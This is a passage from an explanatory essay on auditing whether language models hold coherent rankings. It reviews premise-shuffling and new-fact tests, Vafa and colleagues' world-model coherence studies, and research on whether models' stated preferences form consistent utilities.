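The distance effect is the easiest evidence of a model's mechanism to measure, but a model that relies on crude cues, such as which number or unit is larger, can appear to compare ranks, and one that copies stated pairs from the prompt can appear to chain them. Averages by distance also hide exceptions. Only five pairs in the audit are four steps apart, so the wrong answer about 1 and 5 lowers accuracy at that distance to 80%, but a trend line through all eight distances would hide the drop.

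If the prompt states the order, the auditor can shuffle the premises. Eight premises can appear in 40,320 sequences, all of which state the same ranking, so the answers shouldn't change. If they do, the model may be relying on order of mention, or may find some sequences harder to read. Even if the answers stay the same, the model may be ignoring the prompt because it already knows how the chemicals rank. The auditor can test for this by stating the order in reverse. Russin and colleagues did so with small transformers that had learned one order very well. On pairs the prompt didn't state, the models' direct answers agreed with the prompt less than half the time.

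Teaching the model one new fact tests whether its answers are connected. Suppose the auditor teaches it that a new chemical, X, is more toxic than 5, which implies that X is also more toxic than 6, 7, 8 and 9. A lookup table would gain only the answer it was taught. But a model could also get the four new answers right by favouring X in general, since X was the more toxic chemical in its only comparison. Adding that X is less toxic than 4 removes this clue, because X is then more toxic in one comparison and less toxic in the other. Together, the two facts imply seven untaught answers, with X less toxic than 1, 2 and 3 and more toxic than 6, 7, 8 and 9.

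A model that fails this test may still have a ranking. The artificial network in the brispiness experiment ranked both of its lists correctly, but it stored the linking fact as an exception. The test therefore measures how the model updates an order as well as how it stores one. The result can also depend on whether the new fact is given through fine-tuning or in the prompt, because models often fail to draw conclusions from fine-tuned facts that they draw easily when the same facts are in the prompt.

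### Good predictions without a coherent map

A model can make accurate predictions and still have a poor world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and uses no information about the board will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

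They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Both tests apply to orders. Shuffling the premises is an example of the first, because the 36 answers should stay the same. A few spot checks aren't enough for the second, because two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items share 35 of the 36 answers.

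The taxi networks did badly on the stricter tests. The team trained them on shortest routes, on shortest routes with random changes to street lengths, or on random walks through the streets. The score for the first test runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often the network still produced a valid route when random detours replaced about a tenth of its turns.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by probe | Same continuations from the same state | Valid routes with detours |
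|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The first two networks could find their way only if nothing went wrong. The third is harder to interpret. It handled detours very well, but about half the time it failed to treat different routes to the same state alike, and the street map that the team reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets. Incoherence is a reason to worry about how a model may behave in new situations, but it doesn't always lead to failure in a particular one.

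Some of the incoherence may come from the networks' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with much narrower networks of 48 layers, and found that adding layers helped substantially but adding width made little difference. It also limited the test routes to ones that required no more planning than the training routes, because a network with a good map might still plan badly over long distances.

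Vafa's team found similar gaps in language models using a puzzle about order, in which statements place three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after different descriptions of the same situation. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the score is weak evidence about current models, but the test would work just as well on them.

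Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test how a network generalizes when it learns something new. They fine-tune it on a small set of examples in which the answer depends only on the true state, then check its answers on the remaining examples. This resembles teaching the model one new fact. An ordinary probe can't show which description of the world a network uses if several can be read from its activity, and this test addresses that weakness.

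In one of their tasks, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the network predicts the legal moves perfectly. The team then gave each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the network on some of the sequences. A transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for giving sequences that end in the same position the same label, and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Before any training on the walks, the transformer had scored 0.27 and 0.74, so the training raised its first score but lowered its second.

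Networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, such as the three middle positions on this line. In this respect they were much like a learner in the seven-item test that knows the ends of the list but little about the middle.

In a larger experiment, a transformer's predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions. After it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions followed a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems, rather than Newton's law. This is good evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's concepts by default, but weaker evidence that they are absent from its activity, because fine-tuning may settle on some other feature that fits the small dataset.

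### Do a model's preferences form a ranking?

An auditor may also want to know what a model prefers. There is no correct order to compare the answers with, so their consistency matters more. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the probability of choosing x over y as

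Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The formula amounts to rank comparison with noise, and it predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Linear probes could read the utilities fairly well from the activity of larger models. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the questions were translated or embedded in software logs. These results cover the first two grades of evidence, along with robustness to wording.

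However, a 1% rate of cyclic triples allows many exceptions. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, and one reversed pair can make at most 498 of them cyclic. So 400 pairs could be reversed, however far apart their items, without the rate reaching 1%. The team's method for choosing questions also favours pairs whose fitted utilities are close, so it is least likely to select an exception like the one in the nine-item audit, where the items are far apart.

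Mazeika and colleagues also averaged each choice over both orders of presentation. If a model always leans towards the first option by the same amount, averaging rightly cancels this out. If the lean varies between pairs, averaging can create a ranking that the model never shows:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-named item shown first | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
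| First-named item shown second | 30% | 30% | 80% | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | A, B, C |

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something close to this. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and presenting each pair in both orders. That gave 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity and order. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Averaging across all of a model's sets gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched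 none of the rankings from their separate sets.

Wasson and colleagues call the structure partial and unstable. It is certainly unstable, but 36 of the 60 sets fit a ranking, whereas only about one in 416 would if the majority choice on each of the 21 pairs were a coin flip. The models had to answer without reasoning, and might be more stable if allowed to reason.

Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. If a model follows the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that such mixtures of rankings explain many of the inconsistencies in models' choices. They asked seven models to compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly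 all cases, their test rejected the hypothesis that a single ranking plus noise produced the answers, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

They present this as a challenge to Mazeika and colleagues, but it only partly succeeds. The test assumes that noise affects every item equally, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as either. Mazeika's formula allows some items to be noisier. If A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 84% and A beats C only 69%. These choices fail the test even though a single ranking produced them. Cycles are stronger evidence, because no choice of variances can produce them. Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an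 old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one ranking did, with the largest gains on the half-life and runaway-car tasks. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture shrank to a single ranking. The factual tasks are the most useful for an auditor. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The model seems confused about Denver in particular, and an average rank would conceal that. The separate rankings only describe the models' choices statistically, since the team didn't look for them in the models' activity.

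A consistent ranking of stated preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four domains and predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. The choices also passed its transitivity checks. But its main finding is a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link, with the largest models picking their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions.

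### What an audit can already use

Researchers have read, erased and inverted learned rankings in small transformers. In large language models, edits have changed answers about dates, months and positions in a list, though some edits were more precise than others. Zhou's ordinal vector comes closest to the fourth grade of evidence because it worked in new prompts and across five relations, but it represents the order in which a prompt lists facts rather than a real-world ranking. Nobody seems to have gathered all four grades of evidence for a single real-world ranking in a large model.

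The nine-item audit, the test with chemical X and the check for exceptions after erasing the ranks are proposals. Their parts are based on sound arithmetic or on experiments with simpler networks, but no one knows how well they would detect a flawed ranking in a deployed model.

The behavioural part is at least practical for short lists. Asking about all 36 pairs in a nine-item list, in both orders and ten wordings, takes 720 questions. For 500 outcomes it would take about 2.5 million, so the auditor would have to sample. Testing a random third of the pairs would miss a single exception two times out of three.
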